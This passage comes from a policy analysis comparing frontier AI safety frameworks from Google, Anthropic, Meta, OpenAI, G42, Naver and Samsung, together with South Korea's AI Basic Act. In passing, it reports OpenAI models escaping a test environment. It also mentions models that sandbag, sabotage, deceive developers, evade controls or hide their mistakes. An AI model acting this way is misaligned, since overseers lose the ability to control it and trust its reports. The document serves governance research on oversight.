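2. Google assesses how close the model is to the Critical level and draws up a response plan.
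3. If the model reaches the Critical level, the recommended protection is security level 4. Google would build on the measures for levels 2+ and 3, which include controls that prevent anyone from gaining access alone. It might then isolate the weights further, strengthen the security of its data centres and reduce the number of places where an intruder could attack.

Google recommends such strong protection because a thief with enough computing power could use this model to quickly build much more capable ones. It recommends level 3 for a model that has accelerated research without automating it. Google expects that kind of acceleration to come from many models working within a company's own systems, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief.

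Even level 4 is only a recommendation. The exceptions described in the previous section apply here too, so Google could accept weaker protection if it matched what other developers gave similar models. Google also says that these levels won't do much good unless the whole field adopts them.

Anthropic recommends a higher security tier than Google for models that accelerate AI research, but it promises less. Its threshold for automated research covers both models that could replace its researchers and models that could double the pace of AI progress. In either case, it thinks a developer would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, whereas Google would recommend only level 3 for acceleration. Anthropic also thinks a developer would probably need roughly level 4 security for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. For a model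 that helps people with basic training make known weapons, it thinks protection against opportunistic theft would probably be enough.

All of these are recommendations for the whole industry. The company itself promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards and security controls introduced under an earlier version of the policy. Once it reaches the automated research threshold, it must also complete ambitious research projects on security. It must keep comprehensive logs of its critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

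*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic has therefore reached the point at which it recommends roughly level 4 security for the industry, but its policy does not commit it to that level.

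Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter in form. Williams and Freund explain that the first one set out the safeguards that each level of capability required. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement in version 2.2, which excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats it had to stop. The company argued that people trying to make a biological weapon were more likely to get around the model's refusals than to steal its weights. Version 3 dropped fixed lists of controls for future models, which Anthropic had found too rigid.

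Meta has two grades of protection but does not say which attackers either should stop. For High models, it promises stricter access controls and other protections against theft and tampering. For the more dangerous Critical models, it promises to prevent theft and tampering "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition it does not attach to High models. OpenAI's framework also links security controls to its capability levels without using RAND's scale. Of the four companies, only Google and Anthropic let an outsider compare their tiers, and neither is bound to reach the highest tier it names.

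### Testing, audits and resident assessors

External reviewers include testers, who look for dangerous abilities in a model; auditors, who check whether a company has followed its own rules; and resident assessors, who work inside the company for a time and see much of what its staff see. More of one kind of review does not make up for the lack of another, because a company could arrange excellent tests of its models and still break its rules without anyone outside noticing.

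The frameworks leave most outside testing to the company's discretion. Google involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". Meta works with external experts where appropriate, and argues that publishing a model's weights lets the wider community inspect the model too. OpenAI's framework provides for third-party tests when the company thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available.

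Google had outside testers examine Gemini 4 Argon for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But its framework leaves such testing to Google's discretion, so it could do less next time. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar criticism, that Google relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability, and calls the new governance section thin.

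Anthropic's framework goes further by providing for a third party to check, about once a year, whether the company has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This compliance audit does not assess whether the company's decisions were safe. For example, the auditor could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without checking whether the report's conclusions were right.

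Anthropic has a separate process for that purpose, in which outside experts receive a version of the Risk Report with almost nothing removed. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days on the quality of its reasoning, any disagreements and whether its redactions are reasonable. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

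Anthropic is required to arrange this review only if the trust asks for it, or if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the report's public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. November's announcement may therefore have made a mandatory review more likely, but the rule refers to a particular model, and Anthropic's determination rested partly on models it has yet to build.

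Resident access is newer and does not come from the framework. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic wants to let outsiders examine evidence that it cannot make public, such as information that would help competitors or people with malicious aims.

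*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, METR has no regulatory powers and has only the access that Anthropic has agreed to give it.

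Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or details of how Anthropic's models work. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Two reports that METR published on 5 November show how much difference deep access can make, and how much of the evidence the public may still not see. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But it disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Five days later, Anthropic filed its statement that it had met the threshold for accelerated research. The timing does not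 show that METR changed Anthropic's mind, especially as the company had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), considers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both reports, not just the narrow categories it announced for the resident team. Readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust, though that still seems better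 than having only the company's own account.

OpenAI made its own agreements in November, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research (which specialises in deceptive behaviour in AI models), Transluce (which develops tools for examining models) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Their expertise is well suited to the questions about sandbagging and sabotage that OpenAI's framework leaves to research, but no threshold in the April 2025 framework depends on their findings. METR is now assessing both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a mistake in its methods could affect the assessments of both companies.

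The White House has also asked for outside auditors through its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

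Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts work in December may have little to measure a company against besides its own framework and existing law. Embedded assessors such as METR might satisfy the original pledge, which mentions evaluators, but assessing risk is a different job from auditing compliance. The accord will add most at companies such as Google and Meta, whose frameworks do not require an outside audit.

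| Arrangement | Kind of review | Source of the arrangement | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside tests at Google, Meta and OpenAI | Testing of a model | Framework | The company decides when to arrange them |
| Annual review at Anthropic | Compliance audit | Framework | Covers procedure only |
| Review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Assessment of the company's reasoning | Framework | Compulsory only in certain cases |
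| METR staff inside Anthropic | Resident access | Separate agreement | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Embedded assessment | Separate agreements | Agreed scope, redactions and possible delays |
| Outside auditors at six companies | Audit | White House accord | Voluntary, with standards due after the hiring deadline |

The closest outside scrutiny of US developers rests on agreements that are only months old and that no framework requires. US frameworks don't mention resident assessors, so a Korean or Emirati framework that omits them is no different in that respect. It is fairer to compare such a framework with the clauses in US frameworks, most of which promise outside testing at the company's discretion, and with Anthropic's annual audit, which is a firmer commitment.

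## G42's framework in the United Arab Emirates

G42, a technology holding group in Abu Dhabi, published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025 and presented it at the Paris summit that month, meeting the deadline set in Seoul. The publications page on G42's website lists no later edition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' documents and quotes G42's at length.

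G42's framework is structured much like an American one, and G42 promises more than some US developers do on stopping and on outside review. The framework has no criteria for misaligned models and almost no provisions on internal use.

### The two capabilities G42 monitors

G42 tests its models for two dangerous capabilities, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. A model crosses the biological threshold if it helps "an individual with only introductory biology experience" develop a weapon, or if it helps someone design new biological weapons that could do substantially more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage.

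In OpenAI's framework, the ability to coach a beginner in making a biological weapon would roughly correspond to High, and the ability to help design a new one to Critical, which has stricter rules. G42 covers both abilities with one threshold and one set of safeguards, so a model with the second ability would at first need no more protection than a model with only the first.

Testing starts with public benchmarks, such as LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking. If the results don't rule out dangerous capabilities, G42 runs deeper tests. In biology, these may include comparing how well people do realistic but safe laboratory work with and without a model's help. G42 also plans to test models trained on DNA, protein and chemical data, and it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. But Stelling and colleagues point out that G42 doesn't specify what score on any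 of these tests would count as crossing a threshold.

G42 can skip the deeper tests if its model scores lower on the relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be "definitively below the capability threshold". G42 then presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This is reasonable for a company behind the frontier, and METR groups G42 with developers that had not yet trained frontier models. The shortcut should become less useful as G42's models improve, because the strongest outside models will no longer be definitively below the threshold and so can't be used for comparison. It could also miss a dangerous capability, since a model can do badly on a general benchmark and still be good at one dangerous task.

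### Deployment and security levels

Each threshold requires a Deployment Mitigation Level, which protects against misuse of a released product, and a Security Mitigation Level, which protects against theft. G42 defines four levels of each type.

| Deployment level | Goal | Main measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No new safeguards needed for catastrophic risks | Model cards (short public descriptions of a model), channels for reporting incidents, staff training |
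| 2 | Even a determined person cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Filters on prompts and answers, later review of stored conversations, gradual release starting with trusted users |
| 3 | Safeguards withstand sophisticated attempts at misuse | Real-time detection of unusual activity, simulated attacks, red-teaming with specialists, gradual release |
| 4 | Safeguards withstand concerted attempts with state support | Not yet defined |

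| Security level | Goal | Main measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No new safeguards needed for catastrophic risks | None, and G42 may publish the weights |
| 2 | Theft is highly unlikely, even by a state-sponsored group | Permissions based on staff roles, access only from approved places, separate networks, internal and external red-teaming |
| 3 | Security withstands concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets | Approval by several people for sensitive operations, encrypted weights, regularly changed keys |
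| 4 | Security withstands concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights | Not yet defined |

Both capability thresholds require level 2 safeguards on each scale, and G42 must have these in place before a model reaches the threshold. No threshold yet requires level 3 or 4, so level 2 is the only weight-security tier with a trigger. G42 promises only that after a model crosses a threshold, the company will write a more advanced threshold that requires stronger measures, for example at level 3.

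The security goals also do not fit their measures well. At level 2, G42 aims to stop state-sponsored thieves, which is more ambitious than Google's goal for similar biological and cyber capabilities. Google recommended security level 2 for those capabilities in its 2025 edition and now recommends level 2+. Yet G42's level 2 measures are mostly ordinary corporate security and probably would not keep out a capable intelligence agency. Levels 3 and 4 have almost the same goal, so it is hard to tell what the top level would add.

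G42 mentions publishing weights only at level 1 of its scale. Level 2 requires the company to keep weights from malicious people, which it could hardly do after publishing them. The framework therefore appears to rule out open release for any model that reaches either threshold, which Google's framework does not do.

### When G42 would stop

Under G42's stopping commitment, "the model's deployment must be restricted" if the company cannot achieve the necessary deployment level, and "further capabilities development of the model must be paused" if it cannot achieve the necessary security level.

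"Restricted" is weaker than the Seoul promise not to deploy, since G42 could arguably comply by selling the model to fewer customers. The pause in development depends only on security, so G42 could keep training a model it had no safe way to release, as long as it protected the weights. Google's framework has the same limitation. Stelling and colleagues also wanted a procedure for pausing development and conditions for withdrawing a model after release.

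Still, neither part makes an exception for what competitors do, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all allow one in some form. On paper, G42 comes closer to the Seoul commitment than Anthropic now does, at least for the two capabilities it monitors. But G42 also gives up less by making this promise, because a developer whose models are well short of a threshold loses very little by agreeing to pause there. Anthropic dropped its own general commitment only when its models were far more capable than they had been in 2023.

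### Autonomy, misalignment and internal use

G42 says it "may also add thresholds" for autonomous operation and advanced manipulation, which it calls "potential future additions" in its online summary of the framework. In its press release, G42 (2025) announced clear thresholds for assessing biological threats, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and "autonomous decision-making risks", but the framework has no threshold for the last of these.

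If G42 added an autonomy threshold, it would probably not amount to a misalignment criterion. G42 describes autonomous operation as a system's ability to "make unsupervised decisions with critical implications", particularly in fields such as healthcare or defence. That description could include a hospital system that never deceives anyone, and it might exclude a coding agent that hides its mistakes from its developers.

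G42's framework has no test or threshold for a model that deceives its developers or resists oversight. Stelling and colleagues found no coverage of loss of control or automated AI research, and no plan for assurance processes, their term for ways of gathering positive evidence that a model is safe when security and misuse filters are not enough. The lack of a threshold for automated research also affects security, because Google and Anthropic both recommend their strongest protection for models with that capability.

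G42 did consider autonomy. Its first list of possible dangers included "autonomous operations in specialized fields", and it then narrowed the list according to each capability's potential impact and how feasible it was to measure and monitor. This suggests that G42 omitted autonomy at least partly for a practical reason. OpenAI leaves deceptive behaviour to research for a similar reason.

G42 also said it could expand the list for reasons including changes in industry standards and "near miss" incidents anywhere in the industry. Industry standards have since changed, with Google and Meta adding criteria for misaligned models to their newer frameworks, and a near miss occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. These events give G42 good reason, by its own standards, to look at autonomy again.

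G42's framework has almost no provisions on internal use. Its deployment levels apply to "products deployed externally", and its security levels control which employees can access the weights, not what a model may do once staff are using it. The exception is the incident plan, under which G42 might restrict access to a model "either externally, internally or both". This could limit the damage after an incident, but it sets no condition for starting to use a model inside the company.

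G42's wider procedures may address some of the same risks. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a review committee that assesses AI systems G42 builds or buys, both before development and before deployment. The committee can halt a project in extreme cases. It could well catch a risky internal use, but its published remit doesn't list any dangerous capabilities that would require it to act.

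### Outside review and the record so far

G42's promises of outside review are among the strongest in any framework. G42 will "engage in annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework", and it also promises an annual external review of whether the framework is adequate. It plans independent internal audits as well. The adequacy review goes further than Anthropic's audit of procedure, although it covers the framework's rules and not G42's decisions about particular models.

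G42's framework leaves outside testing of models to the company's discretion, as the US frameworks do. G42 will seek expert advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to let outside evaluators report without interference. The company's leadership receives detailed test results at least every six months. G42 promises to publish the framework and an annual transparency report, and the UAE government receives more detailed information than the public. The clauses on audits and external reviews do not commit G42 to publishing the findings.

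G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the company's most capable models. All four of its original members were G42 executives, and its leader, Andrew Jackson, was also chief executive of Inception, a G42 company. Stelling and colleagues found no provision for oversight by a committee of the board of directors or by a body outside it. The external audits are therefore the framework's main independent check, and their value depends heavily on whether they take place and what anyone learns from them.

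Cabral reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* that G42 planned to introduce the framework in stages, with foundational security in the first six months and the operational rollout within twelve. Counted from the framework's publication, the first annual audit and adequacy review should have been finished by about February 2026.

The public evidence of progress is thin:

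- The first transparency report appeared in October 2025, within the promised year. It describes G42's principles, committees and procedures, and G42 said that it intended to update the report annually.
- Some of the governance was still new at that point. The top oversight body for responsible AI had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had barely started work. A Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee appears in the report, possibly as the successor to the original board.
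- When it announced the framework, G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform that measures models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. This shows that the company had built some relevant tests, but a ranking of models is different from a decision about whether one of them has crossed a threshold.

Among its publications, G42 lists no external audit, no review of the framework's adequacy, no second transparency report and no assessment of a released model against the two thresholds. The audits may have happened in private. An assessment could also be in a model card, although according to the framework these cards cover a model's performance on public benchmarks, not against the thresholds. For now, an outsider can confirm that G42 set up committees and published one report, but has little basis for saying that the framework has affected the release of any model.

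### The role of METR and SaferAI

G42 wrote the framework with help from METR and from SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Both helped to narrow the list of capabilities. A SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues rates G42 the best of the twelve companies on audits and decision-making, and discloses that SaferAI contributed to writing the framework. Readers may want to discount the rating a little, though they can check the quoted clauses themselves.

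The advisers' involvement probably explains why G42's framework has the same main parts as the early American ones, since METR first proposed this kind of policy. The framework's clauses are therefore weak evidence of a distinctly Emirati view of AI risk. G42 may also have had commercial reasons to adopt a format that American companies would recognise, since it named Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as partners in the same announcement.

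The commitments are still binding on G42. With expert help, a Gulf company accepted clauses on pausing development and on annual outside audits, which is evidence that such clauses can suit developers outside the United States.

A lack of expertise does not easily explain the missing clauses. METR had published its argument about the dangers of internal use a month before G42's framework came out, so at least one of G42's advisers knew the issue well. G42 may have thought the danger remote because its models were far from the frontier, or it may have rejected a suggestion to include the clauses. The published documents do not show which. G42's framework also does not address loss of control, and Stelling and colleagues found the same omission in two US frameworks, Amazon's and Meta's first.

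The Technology Innovation Institute, the other Emirati signatory, appears to have published nothing comparable. METR's December 2025 list of twelve developers with frameworks did not include it.

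## Naver's and Samsung's frameworks in South Korea

Naver published its first AI Safety Framework, which it called a beta, on 17 June 2024, less than a month after the Seoul summit and about eight months before G42 published its own. The beta covered the risks of people losing control of AI and misusing it. In version 2.0, published on 7 July 2026, Naver shifted the focus to harm that its own services might cause, dropped loss of control from its list of risks, and removed its rules for withholding a release.

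### The 2024 beta

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) covers two risks, loss of control and misuse, with a separate tool for each. It defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", as distinct from the effects of today's automation. It defines misuse as turning a system against its original purpose, such as by using it to develop biochemical weapons.

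To address loss-of-control risk, Naver sorted AI systems into three grades by technical level: hyperscale, frontier and future. Only frontier systems, the most capable ones available now or in the next few years, had an evaluation schedule. Naver aimed to assess them every three months, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold, and suggested using training computation as a guide to performance. The sixfold threshold is much higher than the doubling in OpenAI's first framework, although the quarterly review would usually have come first.

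The sixfold rule set when Naver would test a model, but it was not a capability threshold, because Naver named no dangerous ability that would trigger stronger safeguards. The beta mentioned loss of control but did not specify a test for it, a result that would count as alarming, or a step to take after a bad result. The safety datasets Naver listed were specific to Korean culture and society, and would probably reveal little about whether a model could resist its developers.

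Naver's rules on misuse were firmer, because they said what would happen to a release.

| Type of system | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General purpose | Release, then monitor | Withhold until more safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open to authorised users only | Do not release |

When Naver announced the framework, it gave the development of biochemical materials as an example of a special purpose. The rules for systems with a high need for safeguards amounted to a commitment to withhold release, with no exception based on competitors' actions. They had two weaknesses: Naver did not say how its staff would decide that the need was high, and it thought cases that called for an outright ban might arise only "in theory".

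Naver's beta framework had no rule for halting development, as METR also found, so it met only part of the promise Naver made in Seoul. Its release rules also applied only to misuse. The beta did not require Naver to withhold a model if a quarterly review found signs that the model might escape human control.

### What version 2.0 covers

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) builds on the beta's misuse risks and recasts them as risks that may arise within AI services. It sorts these into nine categories by who or what might be harmed (users, members of society or the "AI service ecosystem") and by the kind of harm (to life and physical safety, to economic value, or through unjust discrimination).

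Severe misuse still fits this scheme. An attack with a weapon built with help from a Naver model would come under the physical safety of members of society, though Naver no longer mentions weapons. A model that deceives its developers is harder to place, unless Naver counts itself as part of the "ecosystem", which it does not define. The document does not mention loss of control.

Naver then rates each service, and the rating determines what its staff must do.

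| Kind of service | Rating | What Naver does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating safety afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad use or high expected impact | Notable risk | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Low risk | Sets up safety measures, then responds to problems after launch |

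The special domain consists of the fields in which Korean law recognises "high-impact AI". CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists student assessment and certain decisions by public institutions among them. In the beta, a system was special if it served a purpose such as biochemical work, but a service is now special if it operates in one of these fields, regardless of what the underlying model can do. A general assistant that could guide someone through making a pathogen would apparently fall in the general domain. Naver would have to set up safety measures for it, but the matrix would not require the full impact assessment before launch.

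Naver also evaluates whether a service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output. It uses the results to decide whether the service meets the company's safety standards. The framework does not set out those standards or specify what happens to a service that fails them. Naver would presumably fix or delay the service, but version 2.0 has no equivalent of the beta's written "do not deploy".

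| Clause | 2024 beta | Version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks | Loss of control and misuse | Harm to users, society and the AI service ecosystem |
| Timing of assessments | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | At stages in the life of a service, from planning to after launch |
| Capability thresholds | None | None |
| Stopping commitment | On release only, for misuse | None |
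| Internal-deployment rules | None | None |
| Misalignment criteria | Names the risk but sets no criterion | Does not name the risk |
| Weight-security tiers | None | None |
| External review | Work with universities, users and others | Advice from independent experts, with no audit |
| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board, through its risk management committee |

The beta came slightly closer to covering internal use, because its quarterly reviews depended on a system's capability, not on whether Naver had released it. Version 2.0 refers to services that Naver "develops and uses", which might include tools for its own staff, but all the assessments it describes take place around a launch.

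The Seoul commitments call for security controls on unreleased model weights, but neither edition of Naver's framework mentions protecting weights. Naver may well have strong security anyway, since its search and payment businesses would need it.

Naver's use of outside review has moved from events and partnerships towards regular advice. In April 2024 it held a red-teaming contest in which participants tried to draw harmful output from language models in seven areas, including cyberattacks and disinformation. It now consults independent experts during safety evaluations and on important decisions. It does not say which decisions require this advice, or promise to follow or publish it, and nobody outside the company is responsible for checking that Naver follows its framework. Google and Meta keep similar discretion over outside testing. Naver's arrangement is much weaker than G42's annual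 external audit.

### What Naver added, and why it changed course

Version 2.0 gives more people at Naver a defined role in safety. In March 2026, the company set up an AI Safety Center under its Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer to work full-time on the safety of models and services. The teams that run each service carry out the framework under the center's guidance, and the board makes the final decisions. The beta already gave final say to the board or its risk management committee.

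Naver has also expanded its ethics consultation, begun in 2022, into a review of both ethics and safety. The review covers a service from planning until after launch and involves both service teams and the AI Safety Center. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver had already used it at every stage of the design and launch of AI Tab, a service unveiled in June. Naver also promises to report regularly on its progress and to notify users where they might mistake AI-generated content for real content.

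These changes address problems that Naver's users are likely to face, such as a shopping agent that costs them money. They also cover services that run on another company's model. The beta focused on the capabilities and purposes of individual AI systems and did little to address problems caused by the way several models worked together.

Naver gives three reasons for the new approach:

- It is putting AI into its existing services, including search and shopping, and the same model can pose different risks in each.
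- Its services increasingly combine large and small models, some its own and some from other companies, so a check on one model can miss problems that arise from the combination.
- The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, took effect on 22 January 2026.

The first two are good reasons to start reviewing services, but they don't explain why Naver would stop publishing rules for models. It still develops its own models and could have kept the quarterly assessments alongside the new reviews. It may regard loss of control as a remote danger for models like its own, or expect the suppliers of the strongest models to deal with it. Its framework does not discuss the omission. Google had moved the other way three months earlier by adding levels for misaligned models, but Anthropic had also narrowed its own stopping clause in February 2026.

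Version 2.0 has probably replaced the beta, since Naver writes about the beta as an earlier stage and Lee describes version 2.0 as its updated version. How much Naver's practice has changed is less clear. One edition of the beta names the AI Safety Center on its cover, so Naver must have reissued it after setting up the center in March 2026, and version 2.0 does not expressly withdraw it. Naver could still be carrying out the quarterly assessments internally.

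Naver also leaves open the possibility of covering loss of control again. At the end of version 2.0, it says that AI services are beginning to reason and act on their own within limits that users set, and it promises to examine "risks that need to be newly defined". An agent exceeding those limits would be an obvious candidate, but Naver does not yet define that risk or set a test for it.

### Samsung's framework for AI on devices

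Samsung Electronics' *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer devices such as phones. It has two main processes. In one, Samsung checks and documents the data and models it uses. In the other, it tests each model against public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and has a red team attack the model in an isolated environment. If testing reveals a weakness, the developers consider remedies such as retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the evaluators test again.

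None of the five provisions is present:

- Stopping commitment: choosing a safer model is the nearest thing to one, but Samsung does not say that it would withhold a product if no model were safe enough.
- Internal-deployment rules: the framework does not deal with use by Samsung's own staff.
- Misalignment criteria: the benchmarks and security tests are not aimed at deception of developers or resistance to oversight.
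- Weight-security tiers: Samsung promises to secure its data, but does not grade protection for weights.
- External review: Samsung's own teams do the testing, and no outsider has to check it.

Some of these gaps matter less for the products Samsung has in mind. A model that runs on a phone has to be stored there, so it would make little sense to guard its weights like those of a model on a company's own servers. Phones and appliances also limit model size. But the framework does not cover any larger model that Samsung might train or use on its own computers.

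Samsung has more oversight than its framework alone suggests. Samsung Electronics' *AI Ethics*, a web page updated in June 2026, describes an AI Governance Council that reports important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. Samsung also reports testing generative AI for risks including dangerous information and misuse. The Korea Standards Association has certified the home appliance business's AI management system. This outside review covers how one division manages AI in its products, not whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

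On the same page, Samsung says the framework, announced around the time of the February 2025 Paris summit, fulfills the "Seoul AI Business Pledge". It does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it also signed. Those ask companies to set risk thresholds and to promise to stop if they cannot keep risks below them. The framework is about AI on devices, so it was unlikely to meet those requests.

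### What the AI Basic Act requires of the largest models

The third of Naver's reasons, the new law, raises the possibility that the state now does what Naver's beta used to promise. Article 32 of the Act sets safety duties for the most powerful AI. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a Korean news report from November, explains that a system has to meet all three conditions in the Act's enforcement decree before the duties apply:

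1. Its developers have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, counting all its training together.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It could have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The company responsible must then find, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT.

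The first condition sets a high threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 300 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach it. The European Union's threshold is one-tenth as high.

In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model, Korean or foreign, met the standard, though the government expected some to do so soon. Leading American models have very probably passed 10²⁶ operations since then. It is less certain whether any Korean model has, but there is no public sign of one, and South Korean officials describe the country's models as behind. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks, vows push* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, who helps lead the president's AI strategy council, wanted a review in August of whether the national project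 to build large models could still narrow the gap with the frontier. For now, Article 32 probably does not apply to any model that Naver or Samsung has trained.

Civil society groups objected to this narrowness before the law took effect, calling regulation under the draft decree "virtually non-existent", while some in industry said that regulation would hurt competitiveness (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation*, 2025). The groups were right about Article 32 for domestic developers, at least at first, because it governs a class of models that South Korea does not yet seem to make.

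Naver's practice of combining models could also bring it under Article 32. *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), by BSA, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, describes the ministry's draft notice on how companies should carry out their duties. Under the August draft, the duties fall on the developer of a covered system and on any company whose "substantial modification" turns another system into a covered one. If Naver took a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and added 3 × 10²⁵ of its own, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would exceed the compute threshold. Naver would then be responsible for the model if it met the other two conditions and the ministry considered the change substantial. If Naver only ran a foreign company's model that was already above the threshold, the duties would stay with the foreign developer.

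BSA objects that a company building on someone else's model cannot assess risks from the original training, because it cannot see the data or test results. This is a practical problem, but it is also a reason for companies to ask for that information before they start building.

The draft would also require companies to report accidents to the ministry within 24 hours of learning about them, give a fuller account of their response a week later, and submit a final report within 15 days. California normally allows 15 days for the first report. But the Korean draft defines an accident as a risk that has "actually" come about, or serious harm to public safety, because of a malfunction or similar cause. California's definition, as BSA summarises it, includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test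 designed to provoke it. A model that escaped its test environment without hurting anyone might therefore be reportable in California but not in South Korea.

### Whether the Act replaces what Naver removed

Only a small part of the Act applies to the same dangers as the beta. If a Korean model came under Article 32, the duty to assess risks throughout its life would serve much the same purpose as Naver's quarterly assessments, but it would be compulsory. The results would also go to a minister, whereas neither edition of Naver's framework guarantees that anyone outside the company will see them. But the duties that 김 and BSA describe do not single out loss of control, require graded security for weights, or oblige a company to stop training or withhold a model whose risks it cannot reduce.

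The Act's other main set of duties applies to Naver's present business. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, which the law identifies by field of use, and that a system can fall under both these articles and Article 32. High-impact systems in areas such as medicine, energy and transport need a risk management plan and human oversight, according to 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*. Naver took its special domain from this part of the law, so the Act helps explain what Naver added in version 2.0, though not what it removed.

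For Korean models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Article 32 does not require developers to check for loss of control or to withhold dangerous general-purpose models, and Naver no longer publishes a promise to do either. These gaps matter little for now if such models pose little danger. They would matter more if better training methods let developers reach dangerous abilities with less computation, because the legal threshold would stay the same.

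The rules may change before a Korean model reaches that threshold. In March 2026 the ministry started a working group on improving the Act, and BSA expects the group to consider whether total training computation is still a sensible test. The notice on Article 32 was still a draft in August, and BSA wanted the ministry to wait for the group to finish. In November, the president's AI strategy council decided to favor amending the Act and other existing laws over writing new ones (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김 (2026)), published the same month, describes complaints that companies cannot tell who has which duties, and that victims lack adequate procedures to establish who is responsible when an AI system causes an accident by acting on its own.

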